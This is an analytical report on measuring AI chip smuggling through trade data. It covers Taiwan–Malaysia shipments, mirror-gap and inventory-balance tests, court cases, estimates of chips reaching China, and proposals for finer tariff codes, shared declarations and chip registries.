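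Even when Chinese customs receives an honest declaration, the gap can appear between the wrong pair of countries. China would record correctly declared Taiwanese servers as imports from Taiwan, so an analyst who compared only Thai and Chinese records would find no gap. If the analyst compared Taiwanese and Chinese records instead, they might suspect the Taiwanese factory despite its truthful declarations.

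### A national balance of accelerators

A different test asks whether the accelerators that entered a country are still there. Nuclear inspectors use a similar balance to check for missing uranium and plutonium. For accelerators, the calculation is:

Missing accelerators = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped accelerators − closing stock

The stock includes accelerators in both warehouses and data centers. If each server in the Thai example held eight accelerators, the country imported 800, recorded no exports and had none in stock at the end of the year. The balance would therefore show all 800 as missing, even though the mirror data matched.

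The test needs very accurate inputs. Suppose a country starts the year with 10,000 accelerators, produces none, imports 100,000, exports 8,000 and scraps 2,000. It should have 100,000 left. If smugglers have taken 5% of them, inspectors will find 95,000.

Whether inspectors can be confident about those missing 5,000 depends on the errors in the two large numbers, imports and closing stock. If the errors are random and independent, they combine as follows:

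Error in the balance = √(import error² + stock error²)

Suppose inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. If errors follow a normal distribution, the loss must be at least about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the error in the balance, a measure of that error's typical size. To detect a loss of 5,000 accelerators, the standard deviation can be no more than about 2,000. If imports and stock are equally uncertain, each figure must have a standard deviation of about 1.4% or less.

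| Typical error in imports | Typical error in closing stock | Smallest loss that inspectors would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.5% |
| 1.4% | 1.4% | About 5% |
| 5% | 1% | 13% |
| 10% | 1% | 25% |

The table ignores errors in the smaller items, so the real requirements are slightly stricter.

Customs values alone can't provide an import count this accurate. At roughly $50,000 per accelerator, an analyst would need to know the average price to within about $700, even if everything else were certain. The count is just as sensitive to the share of recorded imports that is AI hardware. If an analyst assumes 50% and the true share is 51%, the estimated number of accelerators is off by 2%. Inspectors would need to know the number of accelerators in each shipment.

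Repeating the balance over several years helps only with independent random errors. Over four years of similar imports, the total from such errors in the import count would be roughly double that of a single year, while a steady annual loss would quadruple. But if the analyst overstates imports by 3% every year, that error also quadruples and looks just like a steady loss.

Counting the closing stock requires access to data centers or reliable inventories from their owners. Inspectors would also need records of failed accelerators, since 2,000 unrecorded failures would look the same as 2,000 smuggled units. If an owner left a warehouse off the inventory, the accelerators inside would count as missing even though they had never left the country.

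## Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia and the search for diverted chips

In early 2025, Taiwan recorded an unusually large rise in exports of computer hardware to Malaysia. Lennart Heim, who researches AI hardware and policy, drew attention to the figures that April. He suggested that buyers might be rushing to beat a US licensing rule due on May 15, or that Malaysia might be processing the goods before shipping them elsewhere. News coverage focused on the possibility that the hardware was on its way to China.

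### Three figures for the same month

Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* put Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia at $1.87 billion in March 2025. A month later, the same site's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reported $1.96 billion of "GPUs" for March and $2.74 billion for April. *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, repeated the April GPU figure but put computer systems at $2.40 billion for March.

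| Month | "GPUs" | "Computer systems", Tom's Hardware | "Computer systems", TrendForce | "Computer parts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About $56 million | $3.4 million | Not given | $27.0 million |
| March 2024 | Not given | $401.9 million | $161.2 million | $15.0 million |
| January 2025 | $1.12 billion | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| February 2025 | $627 million | Not given | Not given | Not given |
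| March 2025 | $1.96 billion | $1.87 billion | $2.40 billion | $60.8 million |
| April 2025 | $2.74 billion | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The GPU figure for March 2023 is calculated from the reported increase of 3,400%. All the figures come from Taiwan's export records, even though the headlines describe them as Malaysian imports. With data from only one side of the trade, they cannot show whether there is a mirror gap.

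An anonymous account on X compiled the GPU series from Taiwanese data, and none of the three articles gives a tariff code for it. No six-digit code covers only GPUs, so the label "GPU" is an interpretation of a broader category.

The term "computer systems" is only slightly clearer. Tom's Hardware equates it with heading 8471, which covers goods from laptops to AI servers, and "computer parts" with heading 8473. The article says Taiwan's public database shows only whole headings. But it also reproduces Heim's post, which cites "HS84718". The only subheading that begins with those digits is 8471.80, which covers units such as graphics cards.

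If the $1.87 billion covers the whole heading, it includes AI servers along with laptops and disk drives, but if it covers only 8471.80, it excludes complete servers and could consist largely of accelerator boards. The March 2023 figure suggests the narrower code, because $3.4 million seems very little for all the computers Taiwan sold to Malaysia in a month.

The meaning of the parts figure also depends on which code exporters used. NVIDIA classifies its accelerator boards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware. If Taiwanese exporters did the same, at most $60.8 million of boards went to Malaysia in March 2025. If they used 8471.80, the much larger figure includes the boards.

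The March figures could disagree because they use different customs codes, but one series is not simply a subset of the other. TrendForce's figure for computer systems is about $530 million higher than Tom's Hardware's for March 2025 but $240 million lower for March 2024, whereas a broader category would be larger in both years. Either the two series cover different goods, Taiwan revised its data, or one of the articles contains a mistake.

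The GPU series is also not the sum of computer systems and parts. For March 2023, the two figures from Tom's Hardware add up to only $30 million, about half the GPU figure. For March 2025, they add up to $1.93 billion, close to the $1.96 billion reported for GPUs.

The choice of base year makes the growth rates look even further apart. The $1.87 billion is 366% more than a year earlier but 55,117% more than two years earlier, when there was almost no trade. The dollar amounts are more informative. All three series suggest that Taiwan was sending Malaysia about $2 billion of computer hardware a month by March 2025. In the GPU series, shipments totaled $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024.

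TrendForce also reports that Malaysia's GPU imports from February to April 2025 came to $5.33 billion, about an eighth of the $43 billion in revenue that NVIDIA expected for that quarter. This ratio doesn't show what share of NVIDIA's products went to Malaysia, because the price of a server includes other companies' parts and labor, while NVIDIA's revenue includes only what NVIDIA charges.

### Trade after April 2025

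The GPU figures in these articles stop at April 2025, but broader export totals show how the trade developed. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods in the first eight months of 2026, 44.2% more than a year earlier. Data-processing machines made up 33.5% of that, or about $24 billion a month to all destinations. In October, total exports reached a record $96.76 billion (EconoTimes, *Taiwan's October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge*, 2026). With total exports growing this fast, an increase in shipments to Malaysia is unusual only if it outpaces the increase to other destinations.

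Malaysia's own import total is large enough to include the reported shipments. Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin April 2025* (2025) gives total trade of 261.9 billion ringgit for that month and a surplus of 5.1 billion, down from 7.7 billion a year earlier. Those figures imply imports of about 128 billion ringgit, up from 107 billion. At roughly 4.4 ringgit to the dollar, $2.74 billion of GPUs would be 12 billion ringgit, or 9% of Malaysia's imports that month. If nearly all of these shipments were new trade, they would account for more than half of the increase in imports.

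That only checks whether the numbers are plausible. A proper test would compare Malaysia's imports of Taiwanese origin with Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, under both headings 8471 and 8473. If the Malaysian figure were much smaller, some of the hardware might have passed through the country without being recorded in its statistics.

By 2026, Malaysia's imports of capital goods, which normally include servers, had fallen. The Department of Statistics Malaysia reports that they were 20.7% lower in January than a year earlier, at 15.8 billion ringgit, and 18.3% lower in May, at 18.5 billion ringgit. It also reports that imports of intermediate goods were 14.4% higher in May than a year earlier. Fewer AI servers may have arrived, but capital goods also include aircraft and factory machinery. The figures would also fit companies importing more boards and fewer finished servers, since statisticians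 usually count computer parts as intermediate goods.

### Could Malaysian data centers have used the hardware?

Malaysia was building data centers fast enough to use much of what Taiwan sent. The country attracted over $25 billion of data-center investment in the 18 months to early 2025, according to The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. The GPU series totals about $8.6 billion from January 2024 to March 2025, roughly a third as much. Since computing hardware can make up more than half the cost of an AI data center, the imports are not suspiciously large.

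Investment totals are a loose guide, though, because they can include projects that won't need servers for years. Electricity use would be a stricter test. From January 2024 to April 2025, the GPU series totals $11.3 billion, which would buy about 226,000 accelerators at roughly $50,000 each. If each used 2 kilowatts, including its share of the host computer and cooling, they would draw around 450 megawatts. If Malaysia's AI data centers use far less power than that, some of the hardware must have been in storage, left the country, or been something other than AI equipment.

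Even hardware that stays in Malaysia can serve Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites media reports that Chinese clients are the main customers of Malaysia's cloud data centers. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on NVIDIA chips there and take the models home.

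Epoch AI notes that renting computing power in this way was generally legal under the US rules of the time, as long as neither the customer nor the use was restricted. Customs records don't distinguish a server rented to a Chinese company from one rented to a Malaysian bank, so the trade figures can't show who benefited from the growth of Malaysia's data centers, even if every server stayed in the country.

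### Did the hardware move on to China?

The best trade evidence of onward movement is Juniewicz's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian records. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

Freight can't explain a gap that large. Even the 10% allowance the IMF once used would account for only about $0.35 billion. A classification dispute is also unlikely to explain much of the gap, because it is in complete servers.

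A more serious alternative explanation is that Malaysia may have recorded servers bound for China as exports to Hong Kong or Singapore. An analyst would need to check Malaysia's server exports to both hubs before treating the whole gap as undeclared trade.

Some of the servers may also have been legal. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion of NVIDIA's H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the new license requirement of April 2025. Less than a fifth of that trade could account for the entire gap if it passed through Malaysia without appearing in Malaysian records as exports to China. Monthly figures would help test this, because legal H20 sales largely stopped after April 2025. If the gap stayed wide for the rest of the year, it would be harder to explain as legal trade.

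China's figure may also be unrelated to Taiwan's shipments. Because China records imports by origin, the $3.8 billion should consist of servers that importers declared as Malaysian, perhaps because a factory in Malaysia had assembled them. If so, the comparison leaves out servers correctly declared as Taiwanese, and the amount of diverted hardware could be larger than the gap suggests.

Even if all $3.8 billion of servers had come from Taiwan, they would equal only a third of the $11.3 billion in the GPU series, which covers just the first 16 months of the two years. Most of the hardware would have stayed in Malaysia, gone to other countries, or entered China without being recorded under Malaysia. The figures could therefore reflect both diversion and a real boom in data centers.

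WireScreen found Chinese companies that claimed to resell restricted NVIDIA chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one said it had obtained the chips from Malaysia. Malaysia also legally exports hardware made there. EconoTimes' *Malaysia Sets Record RM41.8 Billion Trade Surplus Amid U.S. Chip Risks* (2026) attributes the country's record trade in October 2026 to a surge in electronics exports, which could include servers assembled there for customers in many countries.

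### Malaysia's permit rule

In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of NVIDIA chips into the country. Fortune reported that he and the digital minister had formed a task force to tighten the rules for data centers. Malaysia then had little legal basis for stopping a shipment. As late as June, the trade ministry said that servers with NVIDIA chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law.

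The permit rule introduced later that year covers US-origin AI chips in transit as well as those being exported, so it applies to cargo that trade statistics normally leave out. "Origin" may also mean something different in the permit rule than in customs records, which can list an American-designed chip as Taiwanese if it was made in Taiwan.

Customs officers first announced a large seizure under the rule in June 2026. They had found 72 servers in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The paperwork described the servers as "computer components". Officials valued them at 52.9 million ringgit and said they were due to leave for another Asian country, a shipment that required a permit under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act.

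The seizure of 30 servers in October followed the same pattern. According to Fortune, officials believed one syndicate was behind both shipments and three other smuggling attempts. They have not said where the servers were going. Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026) points out that officials alleged a false declaration and a missing permit but did not identify the chip manufacturer or the final recipient, so the case is not yet evidence of smuggling to China.

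The two seizures show how much the price of a server can vary. The servers found in June were worth about 735,000 ringgit each, less than half the value of those found in October. An analyst who estimated the number of servers in the June shipment by dividing its total value by the October price would get less than half the number officers found.

The seizures total about $25 million, or less than 1% of the GPU shipments reported for April 2025 alone. Malaysia's statistics probably wouldn't have shown either shipment as servers, because the cargo was in transit and its paperwork was false.

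By November 2026, the wider investigation was affecting legitimate projects. Banking executives said that about half of financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The new US license requirement took effect the following week.

In early December, NVIDIA disclosed that it was re-evaluating some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan. *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Taiwan's government was considering wider export controls. If Taiwan's exports to Malaysia fall in the coming months, the cause could be less smuggling, slower construction, a licensing backlog or NVIDIA's review.

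### What the court cases involved

Court cases and press investigations usually name a company and often give a chip count, so they can be used to check the trade figures. Most of the allegations remain unproven. The table combines several accounts, and many of its chip counts are estimates by Epoch AI.

| Case | Status | Scale | Could public trade totals have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees, United States | Criminal charges | $2.5 billion of servers, about 80,000 chips | Possibly as a large gap, but without identifying the company |
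| Megaspeed, Singapore | Press reports and US blacklisting; the company denies wrongdoing | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | No, because the evidence is a comparison of imports with inventory |
| Server buyers, Singapore | Fraud charges | $390 million, about 15,600 H100s | The shipments, perhaps, but not the alleged deception |
| ALX Solutions, California | Criminal charges | About 1,600 H100s | No, too small |
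| Hao Global, United States | Plea agreement | 1,776 H100s | No, too small |
| Employees of NVIDIA, Supermicro and others, Taiwan | Criminal charges | 74 servers sent and 56 seized | Unlikely, because of the alleged false paperwork |
| Gigabyte system in Shanghai | Manufacturer traced it; no charges reported | 72 chips | No, too small |

The Supermicro case is the largest. US authorities arrested a co-founder of the company and two colleagues on March 19, 2026, according to *AI Chip Smuggling* by BISI, a British research institute. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to an intermediary company that couldn't have used so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025.

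A flow of $510 million in two months is large enough to stand out in trade statistics. If the servers had been declared on arrival in China but not on departure, an analyst might have seen a gap within months. But the dates don't establish a link between the case and Taiwan's record shipments to Malaysia in April 2025, because Malaysia was receiving servers for many other customers.

The closest real example of the balance test, which compares imports with what remains, is the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Between 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's own inspections counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. The other 50,000 or so may have been in storage or transit, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none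 went to China.

Malaysia's monthly totals could not have supplied this evidence, which required import records for a single company and access to its data centers. Shipping records from the data provider ImportGenius, cited by AsiaOne, did reveal part of the supply chain. They show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary buying NVIDIA hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit. In late November 2026, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies, including its Malaysian subsidiaries.

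Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025. Prosecutors said the men had misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in transactions worth about $390 million. The government said that servers shipped from the United States had gone on to Malaysia, but that it didn't know their final destination. Prosecutors have since charged a fourth executive, according to The Straits Times.

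Taiwan's export data would not have shown this trade, because the servers came from the United States. US export figures and Singapore's re-export figures might have included them, but those records would have looked normal. The alleged crime was lying to a supplier, and if the customs declarations at each border were truthful, they would have left no gap between the countries' trade records.

The smaller cases are too small to see in monthly totals. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from California to China, using freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore. The Hao Global case is one of the better-established examples, because a plea agreement supports the conclusion that 1,776 H100s reached China. At $50,000 each, those chips would be worth about $89 million, or 3% of Taiwan's GPU shipments to Malaysia in April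 2025.

Taiwan's prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over servers that allegedly went to China through Japan and Indonesia, not Malaysia. Comparing only Taiwan's and Malaysia's trade data would miss such cases even if both countries kept perfect records.

The system that Gigabyte traced to a Malaysian customer held 72 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Bloomberg identified them from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Reuters separately found Chinese central bank records showing that related companies had used up to $270 million of AI equipment to raise financing. Much of the equipment was listed at the same Shanghai data center. Investigators could connect the equipment to a place because lenders had wanted to know what they were financing.

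AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used records of individual exports to find six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies. With similar data, C4ADS found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Such records can show that a named product took a particular route, but they can't confirm the size of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures, because $13.4 million is only 0.4% of it.

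### How many chips reached China?

Three groups have tried to estimate the total. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated it for 2024. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, extended that work to 2025, and Epoch AI built its own model for both years.

Chips differ in speed, so the groups also convert their counts into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by an H100's. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

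| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

Chips and H100-equivalents are easy to confuse. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. That figure matches both Epoch AI's number of chips and ChinaTalk's number of H100-equivalents, which corresponds to only 378,000 chips.

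The estimates agree partly because they share methods and evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI adapted part of the CNAS model. Much of the original evidence comes from sellers in China. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, whose stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called those data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

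Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. Reported cases of diversion, adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Estimates of the number of Chinese sellers and their sales gave about 700,000. The results are close, but both depend on guesses about what investigators missed. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in the reported cases, and no court has ruled on either allegation.

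Trade data can provide a partly independent check on these estimates, because none of them starts from the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records. The $3.2 billion gap would represent 64,000 chips at $50,000 per accelerator, or roughly 95,000 at the average of about $34,000 per GPU implied by Megaspeed's imports. These figures are 14% to 20% of Epoch AI's central estimate for the two years.

A share of that size is plausible for one route among several, but it can't confirm the estimate of the total. If half of the gap were legal H20 servers, Malaysia's share would fall to between 7% and 10%. Chips that importers declared under Taiwan, or didn't declare at all, would raise it.

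Epoch AI also combines customs records with domestic production to estimate where AI computing power has gone. Its AI Chip Imports explorer, summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, puts 72% of the total since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Epoch AI separately estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, so an error in that estimate could change China's total substantially while barely affecting that of the United States.

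## Ways to make customs records more useful for tracking chips

Taiwan's export figures could not show how many accelerators went to Malaysia, partly because no tariff code covers accelerators alone. A government can add more precise codes to its own statistics in a few months, but changing the codes that countries share takes most of a decade. Neither change would expose a trader who lies about the goods, because the records would still contain whatever the trader declares. To catch false declarations, officials have to compare records of individual shipments, which companies and governments both have reasons to keep secret.

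### Finer national codes

The United States already counts imported GPUs separately from other bare chips. Until July 2024, imported processors and controllers shared one statistical line, so data-center GPUs and washing machine microcontrollers were counted in the same total. International Trade Today's *ITC Issues Semiannual Revision to 2024 HTS* (2024) lists the 13 lines that replaced it, including 8542.31.0040 for GPUs.

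The GPU line omits both accelerators on boards or in servers and accelerators that aren't GPUs. Google's TPU, for example, would probably go in 8542.31.0050, which covers other processors.

Adding a ten-digit line for AI servers would be fairly quick. A committee of officials from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), U.S. Customs and Border Protection and the Census Bureau decides on these lines. Under the procedure in USITC's *484(f) Committee*, a request that arrives by March 15 can take effect on July 1, and one that arrives by July 15 can take effect the following January. The requester proposes the wording and names companies that trade in the goods.

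The category should typically have $1 million in annual trade. It also needs at least three importers or exporters in an average month, so that the published total doesn't reveal one company's business. The committee can't change how the law classifies the goods or what duty applies to them. If it refuses a request, the requester must skip the next round before trying again.

AI servers would easily pass the trade test, but neither of the committee's rounds of changes for 2026 created a line for them. USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* for January and February contains no changes to headings 8471, 8473 or 8542, and neither does the July list of the same name. The July list adds lines for products such as organic Brussels sprouts and hydrogen-powered forklifts. The US tariff also changed on January 16 to carry out the semiconductor proclamation, according to USITC's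 *2026 HTS Revision 1* (2026), but the proclamation put its performance test in special headings and did not create new lines for servers.

It is less clear whether China, Taiwan or Malaysia has separate tariff lines for AI servers or accelerator boards. Their codes matter more than the American ones for tracking hardware that never enters the United States. Each could create such lines by adding its own digits to the international codes, without waiting for the World Customs Organization.

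The hard part of an American request would be describing the goods. The committee prefers descriptions based on physical characteristics, but "a computer containing a GPU" would include every gaming PC. The committee sometimes accepts unit value instead, so one option is a line for processing units worth more than $100,000 each. That would include the servers Malaysia seized in October 2026 and exclude nearly all office computers. The line would add little work for officers, who already have the declared value. It would also include some expensive servers without accelerators, and a trader could avoid it by understating the price or shipping the accelerator boards separately.

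A separate line for each accelerator model would be more informative but harder to maintain. The last two digits of a US code allow at most 100 lines under one subheading. One subheading for medicines already has more than 70, and USITC's *Recommended Modifications in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule* (2026) proposes splitting it. A line for one chip model might also fail the three-company test.

### Counting accelerators instead of machines

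The same committee can change the units traders use to report quantity. In February 2026, it added a requirement that importers of parts of communications satellites report a count as well as a weight. Importers of solar cells already report total watts of maximum power under standard test conditions, so US records show the cells' generating capacity as well as their number.

An equivalent for AI hardware would require traders to report the number of accelerators in each shipment and their combined total processing performance (TPP). The table applies this to the earlier example of a country that imports 100 AI servers and 9,900 ordinary computers in a month. Its figures are for AI servers with eight H200s each and ordinary computers that each have a small AI processor with a TPP of 320 (40 trillion 8-bit operations per second).

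| Measure | AI servers | Ordinary computers | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Value | $40 million | $19.8 million | $59.8 million |
| Accelerators | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Combined TPP | 12.7 million | 3.2 million | 15.8 million |

With the accelerator count, analysts would no longer have to guess server prices or the AI share of the trade. The TPP total is a less precise measure of AI hardware because a fifth of it comes from ordinary computers. A tariff note could fix this by excluding chips with a TPP below 1,600, the lowest threshold in the main US chip controls.

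Exporters already need to know an advanced chip's total processing performance (TPP) to determine whether it requires a license, so most of the extra work would fall on importers and on sellers of ordinary computers. Analysts could compare two countries' counts only if both countries adopted the unit. A false count would also be easy to enter, because an officer can't see how many accelerators are inside a closed server.

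### Codes defined by performance

A government could instead create separate codes for chips above and below a performance threshold. US statistics already divide some electrical goods this way. The 2026 changes split certain transistors by operating frequency. They also split inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current, into six lines by power capacity. A customs officer can often read an inverter's capacity on its label, but a server's TPP is much harder to check.

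Performance thresholds for chips also become outdated quickly. A tariff line for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 would exclude NVIDIA's RTX 5080 gaming processor, at about 3,600, but a successor a third faster would reach the threshold. Customs would then start recording gaming PCs in a category meant for AI hardware. Raising the threshold would keep them out, but recorded trade in the category would fall in the month of the change, even if the same goods kept arriving.

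Bands would work better than a single threshold as chips get faster. The codes could, for example, use three bands: below 4,800, from 4,800 to 16,000, and above 16,000. The H200, at 15,832, would fall in the middle band and the B200, at 36,000, in the top one. When faster chips arrive, the committee could split the top band, and analysts could add the two new bands together to continue the old series. The United States could make such a change every six months, but the shared international codes change far too slowly.

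### Changing the international codes

A new U.S. tariff line for AI servers would improve mirror data comparisons only if the trading partner created one too. Giving AI servers their own code in the Harmonized System (HS), which both countries would use, would solve that problem.

Governments propose amendments to a review subcommittee at the World Customs Organization. The main HS committee examines them and assembles a package, as WCO's *HSC Provisionally Adopts the Recommendation for HS 2028 Amendments at 75th Session* describes for the 2028 edition. The organization's council adopts the package as a recommendation, and member governments then have six months to object. Under the HS Convention, an amendment fails if even one objection remains at the end of that period, so China could block a code that it thought would help other countries enforce chip controls.

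The 2028 edition of the Harmonized System takes effect on January 1, 2028. WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* counts 299 sets of amendments, which create 428 subheadings and delete 172. Its summary of the main changes concentrates on medical supplies, vaccines, dietary supplements and plastics, and doesn't mention computers or chips. There could still be smaller amendments to headings 8471, 8473 or 8542, but the summary would probably have mentioned a new category for AI hardware.

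The HS lags behind chip design because each revision takes years. The review for the 2028 edition began in July 2019, before NVIDIA introduced the A100, and lasted six years instead of the usual five because of the pandemic. By the time governments adopted the amendments in June 2025, NVIDIA had released the H100 and the B200, and the Rubin generation has since followed. A proposal based on the fastest chips of 2019 would have been badly out of date before it took effect.

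The next edition of the Harmonized System is due in 2033. USITC's *WCO Eighth Review Cycle* (2025) invites American companies and agencies to suggest amendments, preferably by October 1, 2027, with exact wording and any available trade data. It specifically asks for suggestions covering products that are important in trade but poorly classified, which describes AI servers well. Three US agencies will review the suggestions before the government decides what to submit. Even a successful proposal would produce its first data more than five years after the October 2027 target date.

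Some countries would start later. By February 2026, only 121 of the 163 parties to the HS Convention had implemented the 2022 edition, according to the WCO's *Position of Contracting Parties to the Harmonized System Convention* (2026). China implemented it the day it took effect, Malaysia in June 2022 and Mexico in December 2022. If the same delays occurred in 2033, China could record AI servers separately for months while Malaysia still counted them with office computers, and the difference would look like a mirror gap.

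A new code also has no trade data for earlier years. WCO's *Correlation Tables HS 2022* marks a code with "ex" when only some of its goods move to a new one. If the 2033 edition split AI servers from 8471.50, both new codes would match only part of the old one, and the tables couldn't divide earlier trade between them. Where governments already disagree about a product's code, the tables can list several old codes for it. They could well need to do this for accelerator boards, which some countries put in 8473.30 and others in 8471.80.

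### Comparing individual declarations

Even with better codes, analysts would still be comparing totals. If two customs services exchanged the declarations behind those totals, they could match each export with its import by air waybill number, weight and the names of the parties. For example, if a Taiwanese exporter declared AI servers as electronic components and the Thai buyer declared them correctly, the matched declarations would identify the shipment and both companies.

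Matching would also remove much of the guesswork in explaining ordinary gaps. In the earlier example of trade between Singapore and India, the largest correction was an estimate of how many servers were made in Taiwan. With the declarations, officials could read the origin of each shipment and see which goods were still in transit on December 31.

Since 1990, the United States and Canada have used each other's import records to compile statistics on their exports to each other. This saves exporters paperwork and removes the mirror gap, but it also removes the second, independent record that an investigator would want for comparison. A system for tracking chips would have to keep both the export and import declarations.

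The law allows much less sharing between most other countries. The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement requires members to provide declaration data on request, but only in identified cases where there are reasonable grounds to doubt a declaration. The requesting country must check its own records first, keep the answer confidential and use it only for the purpose it stated. The other country can refuse if its laws forbid disclosure. These terms suit an investigation into one suspicious shipment. To exchange every server declaration each month, governments would need separate agreements and possibly new laws. American law, for instance, keeps export filings from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that secrecy would be against the national interest.

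Companies have good reasons to want this secrecy. Competitors can learn from a declaration who buys a company's servers, at what price and through which distributor. Thieves can learn when a truck carrying millions of dollars' worth of hardware will leave an airport. Most of these objections are to publication, and they are weaker when only customs officers see the data. They are stronger again when the data is shared with a rival government, since a Taiwanese manufacturer, for example, is unlikely to want Chinese officials to have a list of its American customers.

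Officials could also match declarations with export licenses. If a license allows 500 servers to go to a Malaysian data center, each export filing that cites it should count against the 500, and Malaysian records should show the same number arriving at the named importer. If 500 leave and only 420 arrive, officials can look for the other 80.

American export filings already carry the license code, so the US part of this match would need no new form. For servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, US officials would also need Taiwan's declarations, with the license number on them. The match would not detect a smuggler who never applied for a license and declared the servers as power supplies.

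### Model and serial numbers

Adding the accelerator's model number to declarations would make performance codes largely unnecessary. An analyst who knows that a shipment contains 800 H200s can look up their TPP and compare it with any threshold, including one that a government adopts years later. Serial numbers would be even more useful, because they identify the same accelerator at the factory, at the border and in the data center. They would also add little data, since a list of 72 serial numbers for a rack would be a very small file.

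In *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023), Grunewald and Aird proposed that exporters report shipments of high-performance AI chips, and computers containing them, to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which would keep a central registry of who owned controlled chips abroad. The agency could then pick chips at random and inspect them, or ask their owners to mail them in. They also thought a registry could give exporters clearer rules and better access to foreign markets, which might reduce the industry's objections. They suggested raising the agency's budget by around $50 million, partly to pay for such measures.

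They were writing when smuggling was small. Their central estimate was that smugglers who aimed for large volumes could take about 5,500 chips to China in 2025, although their range extended to 200,000. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 466,000. A registry of shipments on that scale would need a proper database and a way to record resales, but random inspection would still be practical, because the number of checks depends mainly on the share of chips that is missing:

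Chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of chips checked)

If 5% of a country's registered accelerators have disappeared, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% have disappeared, the same chance requires about 300 checks. Random checks require much less precision than the balance test, but inspectors would still need access to data centers and records of accelerators that had failed or gone for repair.

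The table compares how these measures would handle three kinds of deception, assuming that every country on the route takes part.

| Measure | Exporter hides the servers, importer declares them | Both traders call the servers power supplies | Traders declare the servers honestly, then smuggle them onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tariff code | Leaves a gap, without showing the cause | Misses it | Misses it |
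| Accelerator count on declarations | Leaves a gap in the number of accelerators | Misses it | Misses it |
| Exchange of declarations | Identifies the shipment | Misses it, unless the weight or price looks wrong | Misses it |
| Matching with licenses | Misses it if the exporter cites no license | Misses it | Misses it |
| Factory registry with inspections | Can find the accelerators missing | Can find the accelerators missing | Can find the accelerators missing |

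The registry does better because it starts with a factory's record and doesn't depend on what the smuggler tells customs, but it still has weaknesses. A smuggler could remove the accelerators from a server and leave the server's serial number on the empty machine, so the registry has to cover the accelerators themselves. Someone could also copy a genuine number onto another chip, and inspectors might notice only when the same number turned up in two places. Random checks also wouldn't reach any chips that a factory left off the registry.

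### What an AI agreement would need

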